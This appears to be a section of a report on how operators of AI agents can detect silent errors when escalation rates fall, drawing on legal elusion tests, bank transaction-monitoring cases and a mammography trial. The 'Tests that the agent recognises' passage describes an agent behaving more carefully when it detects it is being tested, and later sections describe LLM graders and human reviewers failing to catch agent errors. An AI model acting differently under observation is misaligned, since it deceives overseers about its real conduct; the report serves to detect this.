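Many silent errors never lead to a crash or a complaint, so checking outcomes will not find them. Lawyers and bank investigators have faced this problem for years. In both fields, software selects a small share of a large set of documents or transactions for people to examine. To estimate what the software missed, people also examine a sample of the items it did not select.

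### The elusion test

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for the relevant ones. Many law firms use technology-assisted review. Grossman and Cormack explain that in this process an algorithm learns from human judgements to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Lawyers then read the documents it ranks highest, and the rest go into a discard pile that nobody reads.

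An elusion test estimates how many relevant documents are in that pile. Lawyers read a random sample of it, and the share that is relevant estimates the elusion rate, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the share of cases it handled itself that should have gone to a human.

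Suppose a firm has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers read the 10,000 that the algorithm ranks highest and find 360 relevant ones. They then read a random 1,500 of the 90,000 in the discard pile and find nine more. The elusion rate is 9/1,500, or 0.6%, which implies that the discard pile contains about 540 relevant documents. The review has therefore found 360 of about 900 relevant documents, a recall of 40%, even though about 99.4% of the discard pile is irrelevant.

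The elusion rate looks good because relevant documents are rare. The table compares this review with one that has the same elusion rate but far more relevant documents.

| | Relevant documents rare | Relevant documents common |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 10,000 read | 360 | 8,460 |
| Elusion rate in the sample | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Estimated number missed | 540 | 540 |
| Recall | 40% | 94% |
| 95% interval for recall | 26% to 59% | 89% to 97% |

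An agent's error rate can be misleading in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 ordinary coding tasks, the agent missed 43 of the 50 problems it needed to ask about, yet it failed only 4.3% of the tasks.

### How far to trust an elusion test

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, a number that gives a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin applies to a rate near 50%. At an elusion rate of 0.6%, it shrinks to about 0.3 points, but this is still half the rate the lawyers want to measure.

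Measuring recall directly by sampling the whole collection is harder still. JD Supra's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample* discusses a sample of 383 from 100,000 documents, the size that review software suggests for a five-point margin. If 1% of the documents are relevant, the sample will contain about four of them, and a recall estimate based on four documents can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives the burden of sampling this way as one reason elusion tests are becoming the preferred method. But elusion tests don't remove the difficulty, as the wide interval in the table shows. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately a sample can measure recall.

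The lawyers who read the top-ranked documents make mistakes too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they rejected. In the example, suppose the lawyers were wrong about 60 of the 360 documents they marked relevant and 96 of those they rejected. Recall is then 300 out of 936, or 32% instead of 40%. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes both approaches in its review software, with one test that samples only the discard pile and another that samples the entire project.

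Firms often start with a keyword search and apply the algorithm only to the results, so some documents may never reach it. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* objects to the common practice of testing the algorithm but not the keyword search, because recall should cover the whole search of the entire collection. If the keywords drop 30% of the relevant documents and the later steps find 90% of the rest, overall recall is 63%, but a sample of the documents the algorithm discarded would suggest 90%.

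### Testing below the line

Banks must check far more transactions for money laundering than their staff can read. Monitoring software raises an alert when a transaction or series of transactions meets certain conditions, such as exceeding a threshold amount. An investigator then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The alert corresponds to an escalation, although here a *higher* threshold means fewer alerts.

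In a below-the-line test, investigators examine transactions that fell just short of the threshold. If many of them deserved a report, the threshold is too high. In an above-the-line test, they examine alerts that only just qualified, to see whether the bank could raise the threshold without losing many useful alerts. Hong Kong's bank supervisor, the HKMA, lists both tests among its good practices for tuning thresholds (HKMA, 2023). Its later review, *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), examined threshold setting and tuning among other key processes.

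The cost formula from the start of this report gives the error rate such a test should find. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, about 25% of the cases the agent only just decided to handle should be wrong. If reviewers find that 40% are wrong, the agent should escalate more borderline cases. If they find 10%, it can escalate fewer.

In the United States, these tests are based on guidance to bank examiners. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the FFIEC, the council that coordinates bank regulators, says a bank's management should periodically review and test its thresholds and have the system independently validated. Its example is a filter that flags customers only when their cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Banks must report cash transactions above that amount, so criminals often keep their deposits slightly below it, and the filter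 would miss those deposits.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. It replaces earlier guidance, including a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance is not enforceable and excludes simple rule-based systems, generative AI and agentic AI, so a bank that used an AI agent to clear alerts would have to design most of the testing itself.

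### U.S. Bank stops testing

U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the country, had good evidence that its limits on money-laundering alerts were too strict. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the bank capped alerts based on staffing rather than risk. When it tested transactions below the alert threshold, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them, and sometimes as many as 80%. Staff repeatedly asked for more resources and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests instead.

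At 25%, leaving such transactions alone makes sense only if a missed report is less than four times as bad as an investigation. At 80%, it has to be less than 1.25 times as bad. The bank was also breaking the law, so it wasn't free to make this trade-off as it liked. Its parent company agreed in 2018 to pay $528 million.

A cap also lowers the alert rate when business grows. If a bank caps alerts at 1,000 a month and its monthly transactions double from one million to two million, the share that raises an alert halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, although neither the software nor the customers have changed. A company that limits its agent to a fixed number of escalations per day, to protect its staff, would see the same fall as its agent's workload grew.

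### Payments that TD Bank did not monitor

A below-the-line test covers only transactions that the software has screened. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* reports that 92% of TD Bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank had excluded all domestic electronic transfers through the ACH network, most checks and several other types of transaction. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

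The bank used unsuitable rules for some of the payments it did monitor. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces these laws, describes how TD Bank applied rules designed for wire transfers to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. One rule raised an alert only if an account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. But Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending a whole month's allowance within five business days.

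The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules. Its customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions between 2017 and 2023, an average of nearly four million a month. Someone who saw only the alerts could have concluded that very few Zelle customers were doing anything suspicious. In 2021, an analyst investigating possible human trafficking found that many of the accounts involved had used Zelle and similar services. The software had flagged none of this activity, and the investigation began because an employee had noticed something odd.

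TD Bank had many alerts overall. It brought a 2018 backlog of more than 70,000 under control by 2020, but the number of alerts was still rising in 2022. This workload discouraged improvements in coverage, which would have added to it. When managers discussed which high-risk countries to monitor, they approved only changes that would not increase false alarms, so investigators could remove countries from the list but not add any. FinCEN also found that the bank's early tuning focused on the share of alerts that led to a report, which is a measure of precision. A bank can raise precision by dropping its least certain alerts, even if this lowers recall. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

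While preparing to replace its monitoring software, TD Bank compared the old and new systems on the same traffic. It found that over a test period of five and a half months, the new system would have monitored roughly $1 trillion more in wire transfers. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts.

An agent can have similar gaps. If its escalation rules cover refunds but not changes of address, it may never escalate a change of address, and a fraudster who redirects parcels will go unnoticed. An operator who sees no escalations for some type of case should check whether the agent can escalate it. The operator should also draw the audit sample from everything the agent does, including work that its escalation rules don't cover.

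### An audit sample for scenario B

In scenario B of the worked example at the start of this report, the agent became less cautious without becoming more accurate. It handled 1,400 hard cases and 7,600 routine ones. Its operator doesn't know how many of these cases the agent got wrong and has time to review 400.

The operator draws 200 cases at random from each group. Reviewers find 80 errors among the hard cases and two among the routine ones. Each sampled hard case represents 1,400/200 = 7 handled cases, and each sampled routine case represents 7,600/200 = 38. The estimate is therefore

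80 × 7 + 2 × 38 = 560 + 76 = 636 silent errors.

This estimate matches the true number because the example assumes a sample with exactly the expected number of errors. A real sample would vary, and a 95% interval around the estimate runs from roughly 530 to 850. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because two errors are too few to estimate the error rate of such a large group precisely.

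Without the weights, the result would be badly wrong, because the sample contains far too many hard cases to represent the whole. Reviewers found 82 errors in 400 cases, or 20.5%, and applying that rate to all 9,000 handled cases would give 1,845 silent errors.

A simple random sample of 400 needs no weights. It should contain about 28 errors in scenario B, compared with about 6 in scenario A, where the agent became more accurate. Chance is unlikely to produce so large a gap, so 400 reviews are enough to tell A from B. They are less useful for confirming that the agent has improved, because a sample of the same size from before the change would have contained about 12 errors, and a drop from 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the operator would need to review about 2,000 cases from before the change and 2,000 from after it.

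Sampling the two groups separately also makes better use of the reviewers' time. A simple sample of the same size would include only about 62 hard cases, although most of the errors are among them. It would need roughly 1,000 cases to estimate the total with about the same precision as the divided sample. The best split is proportional to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors, which is √(e(1 − e)) for an error rate of e. Here that gives 190 hard and 210 routine cases, so an equal split is close to the best.

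The groups must depend on something recorded before the agent starts work, such as the type of request or the sum involved. If the agent labels cases as hard or routine, an update could change the labels as well as the answers. An overconfident agent would put many hard cases in the routine group, where reviewers look at only one case in 38.

### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n cases, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, the same formula used for crash-free miles in the previous section. With 300 error-free cases, the upper limit is about 1%.

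An error rate just below 1% still allows almost 90 silent errors among 9,000 handled cases. That may be acceptable if each error costs a few dollars, but not if one could delete a customer's records. To show that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cases without finding one, which is more than the agent handled in scenario B. At five minutes per case, that would take 2,500 hours, compared with 25 hours for 300 reviews.

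The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half the errors, 300 apparently clean cases imply an error rate below about 2%, not 1%. Ideally, reviewers also don't know what the agent decided.

Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for rare, severe errors. If an operator can identify in advance the cases where such errors could occur, such as payments above a certain amount, it can have people review all of those cases and sample the rest. This doesn't help with severe errors in cases that looked harmless.

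### Judging the agent by its escalated cases

The cases the agent escalated are the easiest to review, since a human has already looked at them, but they are not typical. Judging the agent by them alone creates a distortion that medical researchers call verification bias. For example, if only patients with a positive screening test go on to have the definitive test, nobody learns how many of the others were ill.

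In scenario B, the agent escalates 400 routine cases and 600 hard ones. It would have been wrong on 1% of the routine cases and 40% of the hard ones, a total of 244 errors. An operator who looked only at these 1,000 cases would estimate the agent's error rate at 24%, but its silent error rate is 7%.

Recall is distorted in the opposite direction. If every case the agent would get wrong needs a human, there are 880 such cases. The agent escalated 244 and missed 636, so its recall is 28%. But the operator knows about only the 244 it escalated, so recall appears to be 100%. Complaints help only a little. If customers complain about 61 of the 636 errors, recall appears to be 244 out of 305, or 80%.

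Retraining can make this worse. If engineers train the agent only on human decisions in escalated cases, it learns from cases it already found doubtful and gets no corrections on the ones where it was confidently wrong.

### Confident errors

Reviewing cases that the agent only just decided to handle has a similar weakness. If an agent escalates cases below 75% confidence, for example, reviewing those just above 75% helps decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but it reveals little about cases where the agent was highly confident.

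| Agent's confidence | Handled cases | Errors if the confidence is justified | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 200 | about 45 | 44 |
| 95% to 100% | 800 | about 20 | 96 |

Reviewers who sample only the 200 borderline cases will conclude that the agent judges itself well and that its threshold is right, but they will miss the group that contains more than two thirds of the errors. Raising the threshold to 80% wouldn't catch those errors, because the agent would still handle every case in that group without escalating it. The GPT models that acted on false beliefs in HiL-Bench, without noticing that anything was missing, would probably make many such errors.

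A sample of borderline cases can also make the rest look worse than they are. U.S. Bank's tests suggested that more than a quarter of the transactions just outside its limits deserved a report. When the bank later reanalysed six months of transactions with better monitoring, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about 9%. The two figures measure different things, and the later analysis probably reached less suspicious transactions. But applying a 25% rate to the additional alerts would have predicted about 6,000 reports, nearly three times as many as the bank filed.

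An operator can still review extra borderline cases, as long as the sample includes cases from every level of confidence and weights each one by the number of cases it represents. With 100 reviews for each group in the table, a borderline case would count as 2 and a confident one as 8. Reviewers would expect to find 22 errors among the borderline cases and 12 among the confident ones, which gives 22 × 2 + 12 × 8 = 140, the true total.

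## How to tell the explanations apart in a deployed agent

Unlike an outside researcher, the operator of a deployed agent has a log of its past cases and controls which new cases go to people. Together, these are usually enough to explain a fall in the escalation rate. The operator should do the quick checks first, because a change in what the dashboard counts can make the slower ones pointless.

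### What changed on the date of the fall

The operator should plot the escalation rate by day and list everything that changed around the time it fell: the model, the prompt, the agent's tools and permissions, the fixed escalation rules, the routing of cases and the definition of an escalation. An overnight drop suggests a new release, but a gradual drop could also come from one, because companies often release software in stages, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Plotting each software version separately makes a staged release easier to spot.

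This only works if the log records which version of the agent handled each case. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant for security analysts, who investigate alerts about possible computer attacks. The team revised the assistant's prompt and swapped its model during the study, so the paper warns that its records are not uniform over time.

If the definition of an escalation changed, the operator can recalculate the old rate by applying the new definition to the old log. Suppose the rate fell from 20% to 10% just after the dashboard stopped counting clarifying questions. If 6% of the old cases counted as escalations only because of such a question, the old rate under the new definition was 14%, so the change in definition accounts for six of the ten points. Tamboli and colleagues made a similar comparison for a fixed rule when they applied their old limit of three attempts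 to later runs.

To catch a change in routing, the operator should also count the cases that reach staff by any route. In the worked example at the start of this report, the agent received 10,000 cases and escalated 2,000. Suppose a new menu now sends 1,429 of the example's 2,000 hard cases straight to staff. The agent receives the other 8,571 cases and escalates 857 of them, so its escalation rate falls from 20% to 10%. But staff now get 2,286 cases instead of 2,000, because the agent used to complete some of the diverted ones.

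### Splitting the change into task mix and behaviour

The next step is to work out how much of the fall comes from a different mix of cases and how much from the agent treating the same types of case differently. For each type of case, the operator needs its share of all cases and its escalation rate, before and after the fall. The change in the overall rate is then the sum of two parts:

- task mix: for each type, the change in its share × its average escalation rate, added up over all types
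- behaviour: for each type, its average share × the change in its escalation rate, added up over all types

"Average" here means halfway between the values before and after. With averages, the two parts add up exactly to the total change.

In scenario C, the share of hard cases falls from 20% to 6.7%, and the share of routine cases rises by 13.3 points. The escalation rates stay at 80% for hard cases and 5% for routine ones. The task-mix part is therefore −13.3 × 0.80 + 13.3 × 0.05 = −10 points, and the behaviour part is zero. In A and B, the shares don't change, but the escalation rate for hard cases falls from 80% to 30%. The behaviour part is therefore 0.20 × −50 = −10 points, and the task-mix part is zero.

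In real deployments, more than one explanation usually applies. In the last row of the table, hard cases fall from 20% to 10% of the total, and the agent escalates 55% of them instead of 80%.

| | Task mix | Behaviour | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: more accurate | 0 | −10 points | −10 points |
| B: less cautious | 0 | −10 points | −10 points |
| C: easier task mix | −10 points | 0 | −10 points |
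| Some of both | −6.25 points | −3.75 points | −10 points |

The result depends on how finely the operator sorts the cases. If the log doesn't distinguish hard cases from routine ones, there is only one type, its share is always 100%, and the formula attributes all of C to behaviour. The same thing happens on a smaller scale if the cases within a type, such as refund requests, become simpler. Narrower types reduce this problem, but each contains fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. A new type has no old rate to compare with, so the operator should report it separately.

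### Running old cases through both versions

Replaying past cases can distinguish A from B and detect a change in difficulty within a type, which the split can't do. The operator runs a fixed set of cases from before the fall through the old and new versions of the agent and compares the results. Because both versions receive identical cases, the task mix can't explain any difference in the results.

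The set should include cases that the old version escalated, and each version should also give the answer it would have given if it couldn't escalate, so that the operator can measure accuracy on every case. In A, the new version escalates fewer of the hard cases and would get more of them right. In B, escalations drop just as much but accuracy doesn't change. In C, the agent hasn't changed, so both versions give the same results. About 200 hard cases are enough to see the improvement in A, while audit samples would need thousands of reviews.

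Replay is harder for agents than for models that answer single questions because, as Anthropic explains in an engineering post on testing agents, agents use tools over many turns and change their environment as they go. If an agent looks up a disputed order from March and finds that someone refunded it in April, it is no longer dealing with the same case. The operator needs a copy of the records as they stood at the time. In a conversation, the new version may also ask a question that the old one didn't, and the log contains no reply to it. The operator can simulate the customer's reply or compare the versions only up to the point where they diverge. The operator must also use cases that the new version was not trained on.

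Cost can be an obstacle too. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tests successive versions of an agent that decides from trial data whether two medicines are bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs them in much the same way. One full session costs about $1.50, so the 500,000 simulated studies needed for a single scenario would cost about $750,000. The paper instead tests a fast reimplementation of the agent's decision rule, and runs the full agent on only 14 cases to check that the agent follows the rule. The agent followed it in all 14, including one that it rightly handed to a human. In most of them, a slip would have changed the decision, but an agent that departed from the rule one time in ten would still have a 23% chance of passing all 14.

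Most operators need far fewer runs. At the same price, replaying 1,000 cases through two versions would cost $3,000. But most agents have no fixed decision rule that operators could test instead of the model, so operators have to run the whole agent.

### Overconfidence or a lower threshold

If the new version escalates less without being more accurate, it may be overconfident or have a lower confidence threshold for acting without escalating. During the replay, the operator can ask each version to estimate its chance of being right before it decides whether to escalate. The table compares four versions on the same group of cases.

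| Version | Average stated confidence | Share it gets right | Escalates below | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 70% | 75% | Escalates |
| New, more accurate | 85% | 85% | 75% | Handles them, 15% wrong |
| New, overconfident | 85% | 70% | 75% | Handles them, 30% wrong |
| New, lower threshold | 70% | 70% | 60% | Handles them, 30% wrong |

The operator can't read the threshold directly but can estimate it as the stated confidence at which a version escalates half of its cases. This estimate helps the operator choose a fix. If the threshold is low, telling the agent how bad an error is may be enough, but the same instruction will do little for an agent that rarely escalates because it is sure it's right.

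The model's stated confidence is a weak measure. The probabilities it assigns to its answers are usually a better guide, if the supplier makes them available. The operator can also give both versions the same accuracy figure in the prompt, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did, and see whether they still escalate at different rates.

### Sending a random share of handled cases to people

Replay uses old cases, so the operator also needs a check on current ones. Before the agent acts on the cases it has decided to handle, the system can send a random 5% of them to a human instead. The system stores the agent's intended answer for each case, and the human decides the case without seeing that answer.

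If the agent would have handled 9,000 cases, this sends staff 450 extra cases. Comparing the stored answers with the right ones should reveal about 32 errors in B and about 7 in A. An audit sample of 450 would find about as many errors, but random referral also prevents them from reaching customers. The operator should leave these cases out of the escalation rate, or the rate will appear to rise from 10% to 14.5%.

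Random referral is also an experiment, because only chance determines which cases go to a human. If customers come back less often after a human has handled their case, human handling is the reason. But at a repeat-contact rate of 43%, as in the Alibaba data, a gap of less than about five points between the 450 referred cases and the rest could easily be due to chance.

The agent's escalations are also worth checking this way. If, each time the agent escalates, the system stores the answer it would have given, the operator can compare that answer with the human's decision and see how many escalations were needed.

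### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Mix or behaviour | Replay of the same cases | Confidence against results | Silent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Behaviour | Fewer escalations, more right answers | Confidence and accuracy both rise | Usually falls |
| Overconfident | Behaviour | Fewer escalations, no more right answers | Only confidence rises | Rises |
| Lower threshold | Behaviour | Fewer escalations, no more right answers | Neither rises, but escalation starts at a lower confidence | Rises |
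| Better at knowing when to ask | Behaviour | Fewer escalations, no more right answers | Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better | Little change |
| Easier cases or new routing | Task mix | No difference | No change | Falls overall, steady within each type |
| New way of counting | Looks like behaviour | No difference if the operator counts both versions the same way | No change | No change, if handled cases are defined as before |

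The silent error rate usually falls when an agent becomes more accurate, but it can rise. Suppose an agent handles 800 cases and gets 40 wrong, or 5%. It escalates another 100 because it would get only 70% of them right. An update raises that to 80%, above its threshold of 75%, so it now handles those cases too and gets 20 wrong. The silent error rate rises to 60 out of 900, or 6.7%, although the agent has improved. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the weighted total of errors and escalations falls from 260 to 240. Someone who relied only on an audit sample would mistake the rise for overconfidence, but a replay would show the higher accuracy.

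### A randomised trial of reading fewer mammograms

Swedish researchers used randomisation on a much larger scale to test whether radiologists could do less reading without missing more breast cancers. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The second reading was a kind of escalation, triggered by the software's score.

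The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial covered 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group. An early safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups.

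*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports even better later results, with radiologists' reading workload falling by 44% and the cancers found rising from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

But these figures include only the cancers found at screening. A missed cancer is a silent error that comes to light only when the woman develops symptoms or has another test. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last scheduled one. For a woman who joined in December 2022, follow-up could last until the end of 2024. The results came out in January 2026.

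HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This met the trial's standard of non-inferiority, meaning the AI group's result was not worse by more than a preset margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% gap as a benefit of the software, but the rates imply only about 82 cancers against 93, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial gives good evidence that the AI group did not do much worse, but little evidence that it did better on this measure.

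Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Radiologists might have found them at the next round, and some might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

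At least one radiologist read every examination, so MASAI doesn't show what would happen if the software cleared mammograms on its own. The software also helped the radiologists read, so the trial tested this help and the reduced reading together. An operator who introduces a new model and cuts the review team at the same time will have the same difficulty separating their effects.

Most operators won't need 100,000 cases or several years, because their agents' errors are more common than interval cancers and are discovered sooner. They can still copy the trial's design by choosing the outcome and the acceptable margin before they start, and by measuring both groups the same way.

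### Tests that the agent recognises

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. It can recognize a seeded case by an invented customer name or a problem that is too neat, and a replay by old dates or tools that don't work quite like the real ones. An agent that becomes more careful when it notices such signs will escalate the seeded cases but handle similar real ones itself.

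The operator can test for this by replaying the old version's cases through it and comparing its decisions with those it made in live use. If it escalated 20% of the cases in live use but escalates 30% in the replay, the replay is changing its behaviour, and the replay results for the new version are suspect too. Random referral avoids the problem because the system picks the case after the agent has decided.

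### Graders that share the agent's mistakes

Many operators have a language model grade their agent's work because human reviewers are slow and expensive. If the grader is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, it may fail to flag the agent's false assumptions.

Upgrading the agent and the grader at the same time can make the measured error rate fall while the actual rate rises. Suppose an agent gets 10% of the cases it handles wrong and the grader catches 80% of these errors, so the dashboard shows 8%. After the upgrade, the agent gets 15% wrong, but the new grader shares more of the agent's blind spots and catches only 40% of the errors, so the dashboard shows 6%.

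Keeping the same grader for both versions removes part of the problem, but an old grader may be worse at spotting a new model's mistakes. People should therefore review a random sample of the cases the grader passed as well as those it failed.

### Reviewers who follow the agent

Human reviewers aren't independent either if they see the agent's answer first. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far experts follow an agent when there is more than one reasonable choice. Anthropic wanted to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

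In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to estimate the effect of a fictional advisory service for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts faced four decisions with two defensible options each, such as how to measure productivity. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, which the analysts didn't know. The agent had to argue honestly and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, change its position if the data contradicted it.

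The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Among those who had stated a preference before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. In their later explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could be due to chance. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That is a flaw, but an effect as large as the one on the four decisions is unlikely to depend on it.

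The 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible and some analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing for good reasons. But auditors need to know what the reviewer would have concluded without the agent. With a coin flip, an uninfluenced analyst would disagree with the agent half the time. These analysts disagreed 14% of the time, so the agent's influence removed 72% of the expected disagreements.

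Suppose the same thing happened in an audit of scenario B, where 7.1% of handled cases are wrong. Reviewers who see the agent's answers would then report an error rate of only about 2.0%, lower than the 3.0% before the change and close to the 1.6% of scenario A, so the operator would conclude that the overconfident agent had improved. Reviewers are probably harder to sway when the agent is plainly wrong than when both options are reasonable, so 72% may be too high for most audits. Even half that effect would hide more than a third of the errors.

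The remedy is blind review. The reviewer receives the case as the agent received it, without the agent's answer or explanation, and records a decision that nobody can change later. A second person then compares the two answers without knowing which is the agent's, because a disagreement may be the reviewer's mistake. Asking reviewers to form an opinion first isn't enough if they can revise it after seeing the agent's answer, as the 60% who switched show.

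Medical researchers use a similar method to measure unaided judgement. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatments for four randomly selected written cases and received AI advice on three. The case without advice was also selected at random. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* suggests hiring independent analysts to reassess some of the security alerts, since the analysts who used the assistant were influenced by its reasoning. Those who used it had also chosen which alerts to bring to it, so the alerts were not a random sample.

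Blind review takes more work because the reviewer has to redo the task instead of checking the result. This is seldom realistic for a coding task that took a day. But the reviewer can still examine the finished code without reading the agent's account of it, much as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the agent's actions but not its explanations.

### Deciding whether to give the agent more authority

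Operators often watch the escalation rate to decide when an agent can do more on its own. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, recommends increasing autonomy in stages. At first the agent only suggests actions, then it acts with approval, and finally it acts alone within limits while people handle exceptions. Before each increase, GitLab says, operators should set an explicit threshold for accuracy or success over enough cases. It also lists useful signals, such as how often the agent returns work to people, whether it keeps stopping for the same reason, and what share of its tasks it completes unaided.

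Setting an explicit threshold is good advice, but the other signals can't distinguish a better agent from a less cautious one. In both A and B, the agent stops half as often and finishes 90% of its cases without help instead of 80%. Accuracy would distinguish them, but only if the operator measures it with blind review. GitLab also suggests tracking how often people accept the agent's output, but that rate will be highest where reviewers approve output without reading it. GitLab does warn about this rubber-stamping.

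GitLab also advises readers to interpret a rising stop rate as the agent correctly refusing to go beyond its evidence. That may be true, but if a falling rate justifies more autonomy and a rising rate shows good judgement, no change in the rate can count against the agent. Salesforce's two reports had the same problem. Once a step has passed its threshold, GitLab wants reviewers to ask regularly why autonomy *hasn't* widened, so anyone who wants to wait has to justify waiting. This is reasonable if the threshold covers silent errors, but risky if people have relied mainly on the stop rate.

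Good results also apply only to the mix of cases that produced them. The agent in scenario C has a silent error rate of 1.6% because few of its cases are hard. Suppose its operator moves it to a department where half of the cases are hard. Out of 10,000 cases there, it handles 4,750 routine ones, getting about 48 wrong, and 1,000 hard ones, getting 400 wrong. Its silent error rate is now 7.8%, nearly five times as high, although the agent hasn't changed. An operator who knows the error rate for each type of case can predict this before the move, but has nothing to base a prediction on for types of case that the agent has never handled.

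The evidence also applies only to the version that produced it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Among interval cancers, the two were practically the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. In MASAI, whether a woman gets a second reading depends on the top score, so an update would change which women get one. This update looks like an improvement, but the trial didn't test it, and another update might make the scores worse. When an agent's model is updated, its operators should at least run a new replay before letting it keep its existing authority.

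Giving an agent more authority also changes how often it should escalate. Suppose an agent can approve refunds of up to $50, and an error costs four times as much as an escalation. The agent should escalate when it is less than 75% confident in its decision. If the operator raises the limit to $500, and an error on the larger refunds costs 40 times as much as an escalation, the threshold for those refunds should be 97.5%. A well-behaved agent would escalate many of the larger refunds at first, so the operator should worry if it doesn't.
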